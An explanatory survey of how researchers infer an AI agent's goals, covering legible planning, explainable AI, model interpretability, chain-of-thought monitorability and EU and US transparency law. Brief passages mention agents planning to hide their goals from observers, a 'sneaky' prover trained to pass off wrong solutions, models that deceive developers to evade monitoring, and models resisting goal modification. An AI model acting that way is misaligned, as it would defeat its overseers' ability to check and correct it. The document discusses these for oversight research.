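# Interpretable behavior, model interpretability and explainable AI: what each reveals about an agent's goals

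## What are the three ways to understand an agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on its surroundings, observes the effects, and adjusts its actions in response. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives a similar definition. A warehouse robot that fetches boxes is an agent. A large language model (a neural network that produces text) becomes one when a surrounding program lets it run code or browse the web and feeds the results back to it.

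Researchers have three ways to study what an agent is trying to achieve. The first is *interpretable behavior*, which lets an observer infer the agent's goal or plan, or fits what the observer expects. The second is *explainable AI* (XAI), which produces human-readable accounts of a system's decisions, often after the fact. The third is *model interpretability*, which means understanding the computation inside the model. Researchers use the words "interpretable" and "transparent" in all three areas, but the methods need different access to the agent, and a good result from one can leave the questions of another unanswered.

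### Basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it perceives. Researchers often write it as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the series of states and actions in a single run, as the agent follows its policy from some starting point. An observer sees trajectories and has to estimate the policy from them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated grids drawn in text. They ran the model ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each move. These counts cover only the cells the agent visited, but the policy also determines what it would do in the cells it never reached.

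An *observer* is anyone or anything that draws conclusions from what the agent does, such as a colleague working beside a robot, a user reading a log, or another program. The *observer model* is what the observer assumes about the agent, including its possible goals, its abilities and how well it plans. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on automated planning, gives an example of a wrong assumption. A robot with an arm that sticks out takes a roundabout route because the arm might hit a wall on the direct one. An observer who has not thought about the arm expects the direct route and cannot make sense of the detour.

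A neural network's *weights* are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Someone with *black-box access* can only send inputs and collect outputs, while *white-box access* also includes the weights and activations. A customer of a commercial model usually has black-box access, and the company that trained it has white-box access. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, this difference in access restricts most research on the internal causes of behavior to small models and narrow tasks. Developers can study their own leading models, but outsiders then have difficulty replicating the findings.

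### One agent on a grid, described three ways

An agent starts at cell (0,0) on a grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Its goal is either cell A at (−3,4), up and to the left, or cell B at (3,4), up and to the right. Both are seven moves away, so distance gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Suppose an observer watches the agent's moves, and its first step is to the right. If the observer assumes that the agent takes short routes, they will now lean toward B, because that step would be wasted on the way to A. A standard calculation gives how far they should lean, based on how efficient the agent is likely to be. If the agent had gone straight up instead, its first four moves would have fitted A and B equally well. An agent bound for B can therefore make its goal easier to read by turning right early, without lengthening its path. To do this deliberately,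 it has to plan with both its own model of the task and a model of what the observer expects, as Chakraborti and colleagues describe. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), a study of agents in teams, measures how readable an agent is as the probability that a human assigns a particular goal to it after seeing part of its path.

The observer can still infer the wrong goal. If an agent passes through B for some other reason, an observer who guessed that B was its goal will feel confirmed. Agents can also use the same planning methods to hide their goals by modeling the observer, and Chakraborti and colleagues devote half of their survey to such agents.

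Now suppose someone who has not followed the run receives a highlighted map. After the agent stepped right, a separate program colored each cell of the grid according to how much it "mattered" to that step. The map is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. This kind of method is called input attribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such methods indicate which parts of the input matter to a model's output but not necessarily how the model uses them. If A is the brightest cell, the agent may have stepped right to get away from A, or it may have compared A with B and chosen B. The map could look the same in both cases.

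A post-hoc explanation can also be a sentence, such as "I stepped right because the way to B was clear." This sounds reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what caused the decision.

Finally, suppose an analyst records the agent's activations before the first step and applies a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations. Here the probe is used to distinguish A from B, and its output is B. Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about such a result. A powerful probe may have learned to solve the task itself, in which case the answer comes from the probe and not from the model. A model may also contain information that it never uses. To check for this second problem, the analyst alters the activations so that they encode A and sees whether the agent now turns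 left.

Van Duijn and colleagues recount a well-known experiment with the board game Othello that followed this pattern. Researchers trained a small network only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could still recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations, and when the researchers edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Later work found that a simpler probe also succeeded if it sorted the pieces into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, so an analyst who tests only the categories she expects can miss what the network represents.

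Work of this kind belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the part of model interpretability that looks for the internal parts of a network that cause its behavior. Barez and colleagues use the label only for analyses that examine a model's internals and intervene on them to support causal claims. A probe alone doesn't qualify because it examines the internals without intervening on them.

| Approach | Object of study | Access | Who does the work | Test of success |
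|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable behavior | Actions, relative to what an observer assumes | A view of the actions | The agent, by choosing readable actions | The observer infers the right goal or plan |
| Explainable AI | A decision and the account of it | Black-box for some methods, white-box for others | The analyst or a separate explanation method, sometimes the model itself | The account is faithful |
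| Model interpretability | Weights and activations | White-box | The analyst | Changing the internals has the predicted effect |

Interpretable behavior requires an agent, or a designer, to take the observer into account. An analyst with white-box access does not need that cooperation, but has to find the relevant activations among a very large number.

Researchers can also combine approaches on one agent. Arghal and colleagues compared their model's moves with the best possible ones and found that it made more mistakes as the grids grew larger and had more walls. They then probed its activations and recovered a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were. The activations held more information about the layout and several moves ahead before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. The moves were broadly consistent with the map, which is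 weaker evidence than a successful intervention would be.

### The label "behavioral interpretability"

The phrase "behavioral interpretability" causes some confusion because it sounds like another name for interpretable behavior. Barez and colleagues define it as studying a model as a black box, through pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) had already used the phrase in much the same way, for techniques such as changing an input slightly and recording how the output shifts. Van Duijn and colleagues also count input attribution as behavioral evidence, so they place the highlighted map and the record of moves on the same level.

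In all of these uses, an analyst tests a model, and the model doesn't have to act in a readable way. In the planning literature, "interpretable behavior" means a property of the actions themselves, relative to a particular observer. A model can do very well on a thousand test grids and still move in ways that leave any onlooker unsure of its goal until the last step. Writers use "behavioral interpretability" loosely, so it helps to check which of the two meanings they intend.

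### Four things called a goal

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. Suppose the agent on the grid is a garden robot, and its operator tells it to go to the charger and keep off the flower bed. That instruction is the *task*. During training, the developers gave the robot one point whenever it reached the charger and deducted nothing for trampled flowers. That scoring rule is the *reward*, and it differs from the task.

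The charger was at B in every training run, and the trained robot goes to B every time. Its *as-if goal* is the goal that best predicts its behavior, whatever happens inside it. "Reach the charger" and "reach B" predict these runs equally well, and an observer could tell them apart only by moving the charger.

A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's actions toward it. An analyst who examines the robot's network might find a state that encodes the charger's position wherever the charger is, or one that encodes the coordinates (3,4). Or she might find only a learned habit of stepping right and then up that happens to end at B, in which case the robot has an as-if goal but no represented one.

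Developers choose the reward, and they may write the task, but neither choice determines the other two. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Arghal and colleagues found a small gap between task and behavior in a language model. In one test they placed a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, as instructed, but in 17% of them it picked up the key, which nobody had asked for. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

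An observer can't easily tell from behavior alone what goal an agent represents internally. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system whose internal goals differ from its developers' could still behave well when good behavior serves those goals. Failure is also ambiguous, since a robot that never reaches the charger may have some other goal or may be bad at finding its way.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, define a represented goal in terms that researchers can test. It must be an internal state that is in place before the action begins, allows for different means of reaching the same end, and lasts while the action is under way. In one experiment, they recorded part of a coding model's activations just before it wrote a step of a Python program, then inserted them while the model was working in another language, C++. In most trials, the model went on to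 write the same operation in C++, with different code. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal requires such an internal state.

### The intentional stance

The as-if reading of goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the flow of energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but far too laborious. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that the machine works as built, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the board, working out the most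 rational move, and expecting the computer to make it.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) turned this into a method in *True Believers*. We treat the object as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. In the grid example, we assume that the agent knows where B is and wants to get there, so we predict that it will move right and up. Dennett thought the method worked for people, for clams and even, more modestly, for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough.

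It is less clear how much we assert when we make such an attribution. In 1971 Dennett defined these systems as ones whose behavior we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He did not define them as systems that really have beliefs and desires. By 1981 he was claiming that any system whose behavior we can predict this way, reliably and in many cases, is a believer in the fullest sense. He contrasted this with the view that having a belief is like having a virus, which a physical examination could detect inside the body.

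More recent work has formalized the idea mathematically. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a long debate over whether thermostats are agents or only behave in some ways as if they were, and notes similar disputes about language models. Researchers can use the as-if approach to study simple systems like thermostats even if the skeptics are right that these systems lack something important. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. An as-if goal is therefore seldom the only one that fits the system.

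Dennett also acknowledged that these predictions assume an optimal design, so a flaw in the design can make them wrong without warning. He argued that one can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, by examining the machine's actual state.

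## Why do the same words mean different things in different fields?

People need to understand automated systems for different purposes. Someone who works beside a robot arm wants to know which object it will reach for, while a judge who receives a defendant's risk score wants to know what went into it. Researchers took ordinary words such as "legible" and "transparent" and gave them technical meanings that suited their own problems. Clinciu and Hastie note in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (2019) that "explainable" has been in use since the mid-1970s. Researchers have defined it in many ways since then.

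### Robotics and planning

In robotics, a machine's movement is "legible" if it reveals the machine's objective. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) traces the formal definition to a 2013 paper by Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa. In planning research from 2018, a plan is "transparent" if it lets an observer identify the agent's goal, and Chakraborti and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent.

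"Explicable" and "predictable" apply when the observer already has a goal in mind for the agent. An explicable plan is close to what that observer expected, and a predictable plan lets them foresee the remaining steps. Researchers have sometimes confused these terms as well. Chakraborti and colleagues criticize a method that measures explicability by whether people can attach task labels to a robot's actions. A person may recognize that the robot is fetching a cup without having expected it to.

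None of these four properties depends on the mechanism that produces the actions. A robot can move legibly when nobody understands the neural network controlling it, and even a robot running a ten-line program can confuse the people watching it.

### Transparent models and explained models

Machine-learning researchers mostly used the same vocabulary for models that make predictions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to establish what they meant by "interpretable". He limited himself to supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples, and referred readers interested in robot actions to the 2013 paper on legibility. He found that many authors called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that those who did define it meant different things.

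Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to prioritize care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records could not have revealed this problem.

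He divided the methods into *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, and *post-hoc explanation*, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Transparency comes in three kinds:

- *Simulatability* means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A short decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, passes this test. A very deep tree may not, and Lipton thought that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a huge linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs).
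- *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. One branch of a tree might cover all patients with blood pressure above some level. These meanings can be fragile, however. The weight that connects vaccination to flu risk can switch from negative to positive depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution. Lipton noted that deep learning had no comparable guarantee.

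Lipton pointed out that people don't meet any of these standards. We explain our decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. He also described a system in which one model played a game and another put its strategy into words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so its output could sound right without describing why the first model acted as it did.

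Lipton saw value in such explanations because they can be informative and don't require giving up an accurate model. But he warned that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy people may end up with misleading ones. He compared this to college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those decisions reflected racial or gender discrimination. He advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to state which meaning they intend.

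Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. It treats decision trees as simulatable only up to a maximum depth.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a sharper distinction between interpretable and explained models. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow the model itself, for example by allowing only a few variables or requiring that the predicted risk never falls as a certain variable rises. She contrasts this with a *black box*, a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret, whose "explanation" is a second model that imitates it.

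Rudin argues that an explanation that imitates a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the original perfectly, one could use it in place of the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS and used race as an input, and then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. The imitation therefore can't show whether COMPAS depends on race.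 Rudin proposed that researchers call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 items wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the policy Rudin drew from this, which is that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

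Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from data in tables with meaningful columns. She acknowledged that deep learning is much better at recognizing images, where interpretability is also harder to define. Her remedy of using interpretable models is harder still to apply to agents built on large language models, because nobody could work through billions of weights by hand.

Lipton and Rudin also use "interpretable" differently. Lipton counts post-hoc explanation as a kind of interpretability, while Rudin reserves the word for roughly what Lipton calls transparent. Calling a model interpretable because it comes with explanations therefore fits Lipton's usage but not Rudin's.

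### Attempts to settle the terms

By 2019, researchers were studying the confusion itself. Clinciu and Hastie collected dictionary entries and published definitions for "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability", and concluded that authors were using the words interchangeably. One author they quote says he equates interpretability with explainability. Clinciu and Hastie objected that interpreting a model and explaining why a system behaves as it does are fundamentally different activities. They chose their sources by hand and didn't count how often authors used each meaning, so their survey shows that the confusion existed but not how widespread it was.

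In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) reported that researchers had defined each of four key terms at least once as how understandable a system is to people. They tried to organize the terms by separating what a system does from what its user learns.

The Delft group gives the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed house. If the robot says "We should search the kitchen", it *discloses* a decision. The group calls this transparency, and it makes the robot interpretable because a human teammate can now guess at the reasons. If the robot adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it *clarifies* the decision. This is explainability, and it makes the robot understandable. A robot that does neither is incomprehensible.

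This scheme covers goals explicitly, since a robot can disclose that it aims to save all children first. But it doesn't test whether that goal drives the robot's behavior. Verhagen and colleagues define "verifiability" as the extent to which a user can check that the system's reasons make sense and sound valid. A plausible but false reason could pass that check. The researchers proposed experiments to test the framework, such as pausing a simulated rescue and asking which room the robot will search next, but did not run them.

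The Delft framework's definitions also conflict with earlier ones. Lipton calls a model transparent if a person can understand how it works internally, whereas in the Delft framework a robot becomes transparent by announcing its decisions, regardless of how it works internally.

In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues propose another set of definitions, for groups of interacting agents and people. They define transparency as the availability of relevant information and explainability as the provision of reasons. Something is interpretable to an observer to the extent that what the observer sees reduces their uncertainty about it or improves their predictions. This definition includes the goals and plans that an observer attributes to an agent, so it covers both the planning researchers' meaning and the machine-learning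 one. Woodgate and colleagues also caution that more transparency isn't always better, because agents that can see who belongs to their own group tend to cooperate with its members and act against everyone else.

### Legible text and helpful models

Language models produce text, so researchers began to apply "legible" to what a model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) use it for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Using grade-school math problems, they found that training a model only to get the right answers made its solutions harder for people to evaluate.

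They responded with a training game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong. The verifier learns to tell them apart. For a problem x and a proposed solution z, it gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. In the ideal case the game has two properties:

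- *Completeness*: the helpful prover's solution is always correct, and v(x, z) = 1.
- *Soundness*: whenever any prover of the same type offers a wrong solution, v(x, z) = 0.

Real models only approximate this. Over several rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, whose errors had grown subtler. The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

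The paper distinguishes legibility from explainability. An explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether right or wrong, while a legible solution lets a reader check the answer without knowing how the model reached it. A student can verify a legible proof, for example, without learning what its author wanted. The paper mentions the robotics meaning of legibility only as a different use of the word.

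Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use the word in a weaker sense in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They ask only whether a person can follow the *chain of thought*, the text a model produces on the way to its answer. Another language model grades this text from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (entirely easy to follow). Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4 if a reader can follow it, so text can be legible in this sense but fail the test Kirchner and colleagues had in mind. Emmons and colleagues separately score whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer, and state that neither score measures faithfulness.

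Five models from 2025 averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum legibility score on difficult problems, but legible reasoning isn't enough for oversight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was still legible but harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. The paper also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define and measure legibility differently, so their results are difficult to compare.

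*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which a language model helps its user understand the model, not the study of agents, as the term might suggest. The model estimates what the user knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations as a good teacher would. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, which examines the model's internals without its help.

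The approach depends on cooperation, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool for a model that is successfully deceiving people. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internal activity and checking whether its answers fit the changes. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the result depends on the questions a particular user asks, so other researchers will struggle to reproduce it, and that the model's fluent reasons may not match its computation.

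*Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses "behavior" for everything an agent does while it runs, including planning, using tools and recovering from errors. Its organizers want researchers to read execution logs to learn what the agent did and how, because benchmarks mainly record whether it succeeded. Analysts do this after the run, so the agent's behavior doesn't have to be readable in the planning researchers' sense.

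| Word | Field | Meaning | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Robotics and planning | Actions reveal the agent's goal | Observers identify the right goal early |
| Legible | Language-model answers | A reader can check the solution | Readers accept correct solutions and catch wrong ones |
| Legible | Language-model reasoning | A reader can follow the text | High ratings for readability, which people confirm |
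| Transparent | Planning | The same as "legible" in robotics | Observers identify the right goal early |
| Transparent | Machine learning (Lipton) | People can understand how the model works | Someone computes its output by hand, says what each part means, or proves how training will end |
| Transparent | Human-agent teams (Verhagen and colleagues) | The system discloses its goals, decisions or design | Users can report what it disclosed |
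| Interpretable | Planning | An observer can attribute goals or plans to the agent | The attributed goals or plans match the real ones |
| Interpretable | Machine learning (Rudin) | The model's restricted form lets people follow it directly | People can use the model itself to account for its outputs |
| Explainable | Machine learning | Someone can give an account of a decision | The account matches what caused the decision |
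| Explainable | Human-agent teams (Verhagen and colleagues) | The system clarifies how its goals, beliefs and actions are related | Users can answer "how" and "why" questions |
| Agentic interpretability | Language models | A model helps its user to understand it | The user understands or debugs the model better afterwards |

### What laws and standards require

In law, "transparency" usually means that one party owes information to another. For example, Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make its operation transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. A provider can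 do all this without showing anyone the computation inside the model.

Most of these systems don't have to comply yet. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the main duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those in Article 13, now start on December 2, 2027.

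Under Article 86, when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, this duty falls on the deployer, not the provider, and applies even if a human made the final decision. A bank could therefore meet it by explaining how it used a credit score, without explaining how the model weighed the applicant's data.

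It is less clear whether people can use this right today. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 did not change. Article 86 lies outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so on a plain reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk belong to the postponed chapter. Deployers are also supposed to rely on Article 13 instructions that providers don't yet have to write. Courts may have to decide what practical effect the right has in the period before December 2027.

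The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates the start of enforcement to a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must describe what they designed the model to optimize for.

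That is the closest the Act comes to covering goals, but it covers the training target that developers chose, which may differ from the goal the trained model pursues. For the most capable models, developers must also run evaluations, including tests in which people try to provoke bad behavior. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 goes further and lists a model's resistance to having its goals modified among the tendencies developers should consider. The European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to run its own evaluation, although the law doesn't require it to look for internal representations of goals.

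California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, uses "transparency" to mean publication. Developers of the largest models must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such an incident would be evidence about the model's goals, but the evidence would come from behavior that had already occurred.

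In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) links transparency to *what* happened in a system, explainability to *how* the system reached a decision, and interpretability to *why* it did so and what the output means to the user. NIST's explainability concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, so it overlaps with what Lipton calls transparency. The Delft group assigns both *how* and *why* to explainability.

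IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, sets levels of transparency for different audiences, including users, the public and accident investigators. At the higher levels, a user should be able to ask a robot why it just did something or what it would do in another situation. The second question is useful for studying goals because an investigator can create that situation and compare the robot's action with its answer.

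| Text | Main concern | Status in December 2026 | Evidence about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Disclosure to deployers | From December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses | Intended purpose only |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a decision | Appears to apply, with practical force uncertain | None required |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclosure, plus tests of behavior for the most capable models | Applies | What developers designed the model to optimize for |
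| California SB 53 | Disclosure, plus reports of dangerous behavior | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Incidents of deception against the developer |
| NIST framework | Definitions of disclosure, explanation and mechanism | Voluntary | None required |
| IEEE 7001 | Disclosure and explanation | Voluntary | A robot's answers about its actions, at higher levels |

Companies also publish some evidence about their models' reasoning that none of these texts specifically requires. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators, including whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful, and how many harmful actions a monitor misses when it reads the reasoning. Each has appeared in at least one leading developer's reports, but no developer publishes all five. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, which are hard for outsiders to repeat.

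## How can an agent make its behavior easy to read?

An agent's model of its task covers what its actions do, what resources they use, the current situation and the goal. To act readably, the agent also has to plan with an estimate of the observer model. Chakraborti and colleagues list several ways the two models can differ. The observer may misjudge the agent's abilities, as with the robot whose arm stuck out, or be wrong about its goals or rewards. The observer may also see only some of the agent's actions or be unable to work out the best plan.

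The agent then generates plans that would reach its goal. For each plan, it works out what the observer would see and simulates what the observer would conclude. It chooses a reasonably efficient plan that leads to the right conclusion. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe this as a second-order theory of mind, where *theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. An observer who thinks "the robot is going for the cup" has a first-order theory of the robot, and a robot that estimates this thought has a second-order one. The robot therefore has to judge its plan by what the observer believes about the robot, which may be inaccurate.

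If the observer can't see everything, the agent also has to plan what to show. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is sometimes out of sight and has to choose, from several paths, one where the observer can see it and better infer what is going on.

### Explicability, predictability and legibility

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on planning around people, give a score for each of these properties. For *explicability*, it depends on the distance D between the agent's plan π and the nearest plan π′ that the observer expected:

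explicability(π) increases as min D(π, π′) decreases

The distance could be a difference in cost or in the actions used. The agent looks for the highest-scoring plan that works in its own model.

*Predictability* depends on how many ways to finish the observer can imagine after the agent's first few steps:

predictability(first steps) ∝ 1 / (number of completions the observer considers possible)

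For *legibility*, where the observer doesn't know the goal, the simplest score counts the goals that still fit:

legibility(π) ∝ 1 / (number of candidate goals consistent with what the observer saw)

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the three properties with grids on which an agent can't move backwards. The first grid has three possible goals. A legible plan reveals the agent's actual goal with its first move, while another plan leaves all three likely early on. The second grid is the one with the protruding arm, where the straight plan is explicable and the robot's detour is not. The third grid has several equally short routes to a known goal. The predictable plan leaves only one way to finish after its first move, while the other plans leave two.

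All the plans on the third grid are explicable, because the observer would accept any of them as a sensible way to reach the goal, but only one is predictable. A plan can also be predictable but not explicable. Once the robot with the protruding arm has begun its detour, an observer may foresee every remaining step and still wonder why it went that way. This can only happen after the agent has started moving, because before the first step observers can only predict a plan they would have expected.

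These properties can change during a run, since an odd first move may make sense after the third. Their importance may also change over time. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behavior less as they get used to a robot's quirks. Legibility remains useful, though, because a person who knows the robot well still has to find out which of its several jobs it is doing today.

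People's expectations are easier to estimate for movement than for tasks. People generally expect a moving robot to take a short path, but they may disagree widely about how it should tidy an office. Some researchers have learned these expectations from crowds of people who labeled robot plans. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that expectations learned this way will fit any one individual. They also point out that people may report what they would like instead of what they expect. Someone who objects to a robot vacuuming at night might not want it to do that, or might not have thought it was designed to.

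### How to calculate legibility

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) explain the conflict by the direction of the observer's inference. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. They compare legible motion to the handwriting we produce when we make an effort for a reader, and predictable motion to the usual scrawl our friends would expect in our diaries.

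Their calculation assumes that the observer expects the agent to be efficient. It starts from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a goal, given the path so far, is proportional to the probability of that path given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was at the start. Less efficient paths are possible but exponentially less likely. There are many ways to complete a path, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate them all with the cheapest one. If every goal is equally likely at the start, this gives:

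P(goal | moves) ∝ exp(−extra cost)

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest remaining cost − cheapest cost from the start

The extra cost is the size of the detour that the agent has made if it is heading for that goal.

The agent is again at (0,0), with goal A at (−3,4) and goal B at (3,4). Each move costs 1, and both goals are seven moves away. If the agent steps left, it is six moves from A, so its extra cost for A is 1 + 6 − 7 = 0. It is eight moves from B, so its extra cost for B is 1 + 8 − 7 = 2. The probability of A is therefore 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

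| Moves so far | Extra cost for A | Extra cost for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 up | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 left | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 left | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 left | 0 | 6 | 0.998 |

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal G* along the way and give more weight to the early part. For a path of T moves, a version for grids is:

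legibility = Σ f(t) · P(G* | first t moves) / Σ f(t), with f(t) = T − t

An agent heading for A scores 0.96 for legibility if it goes left three times and then up four times, but 0.56 if it goes up first and then left. Both routes take seven moves, so choosing the more legible one doesn't make the trip longer.

Making behavior legible usually makes it less efficient. When a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together, the direct path is ambiguous because much of it would also lead toward the other object. To make its goal clear, the robot has to swing its hand out to one side. Animators have long exaggerated movements in this way, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that the same exaggeration emerged when they maximized the legibility score, although they hadn't programmed it in. The best path depends on the scene. With three objects in a row, the most legible way to reach the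 middle one is to go straight for it, since a swing to either side would suggest a different object. Near an obstacle, the most legible path may pass closer to the obstacle than people expect.

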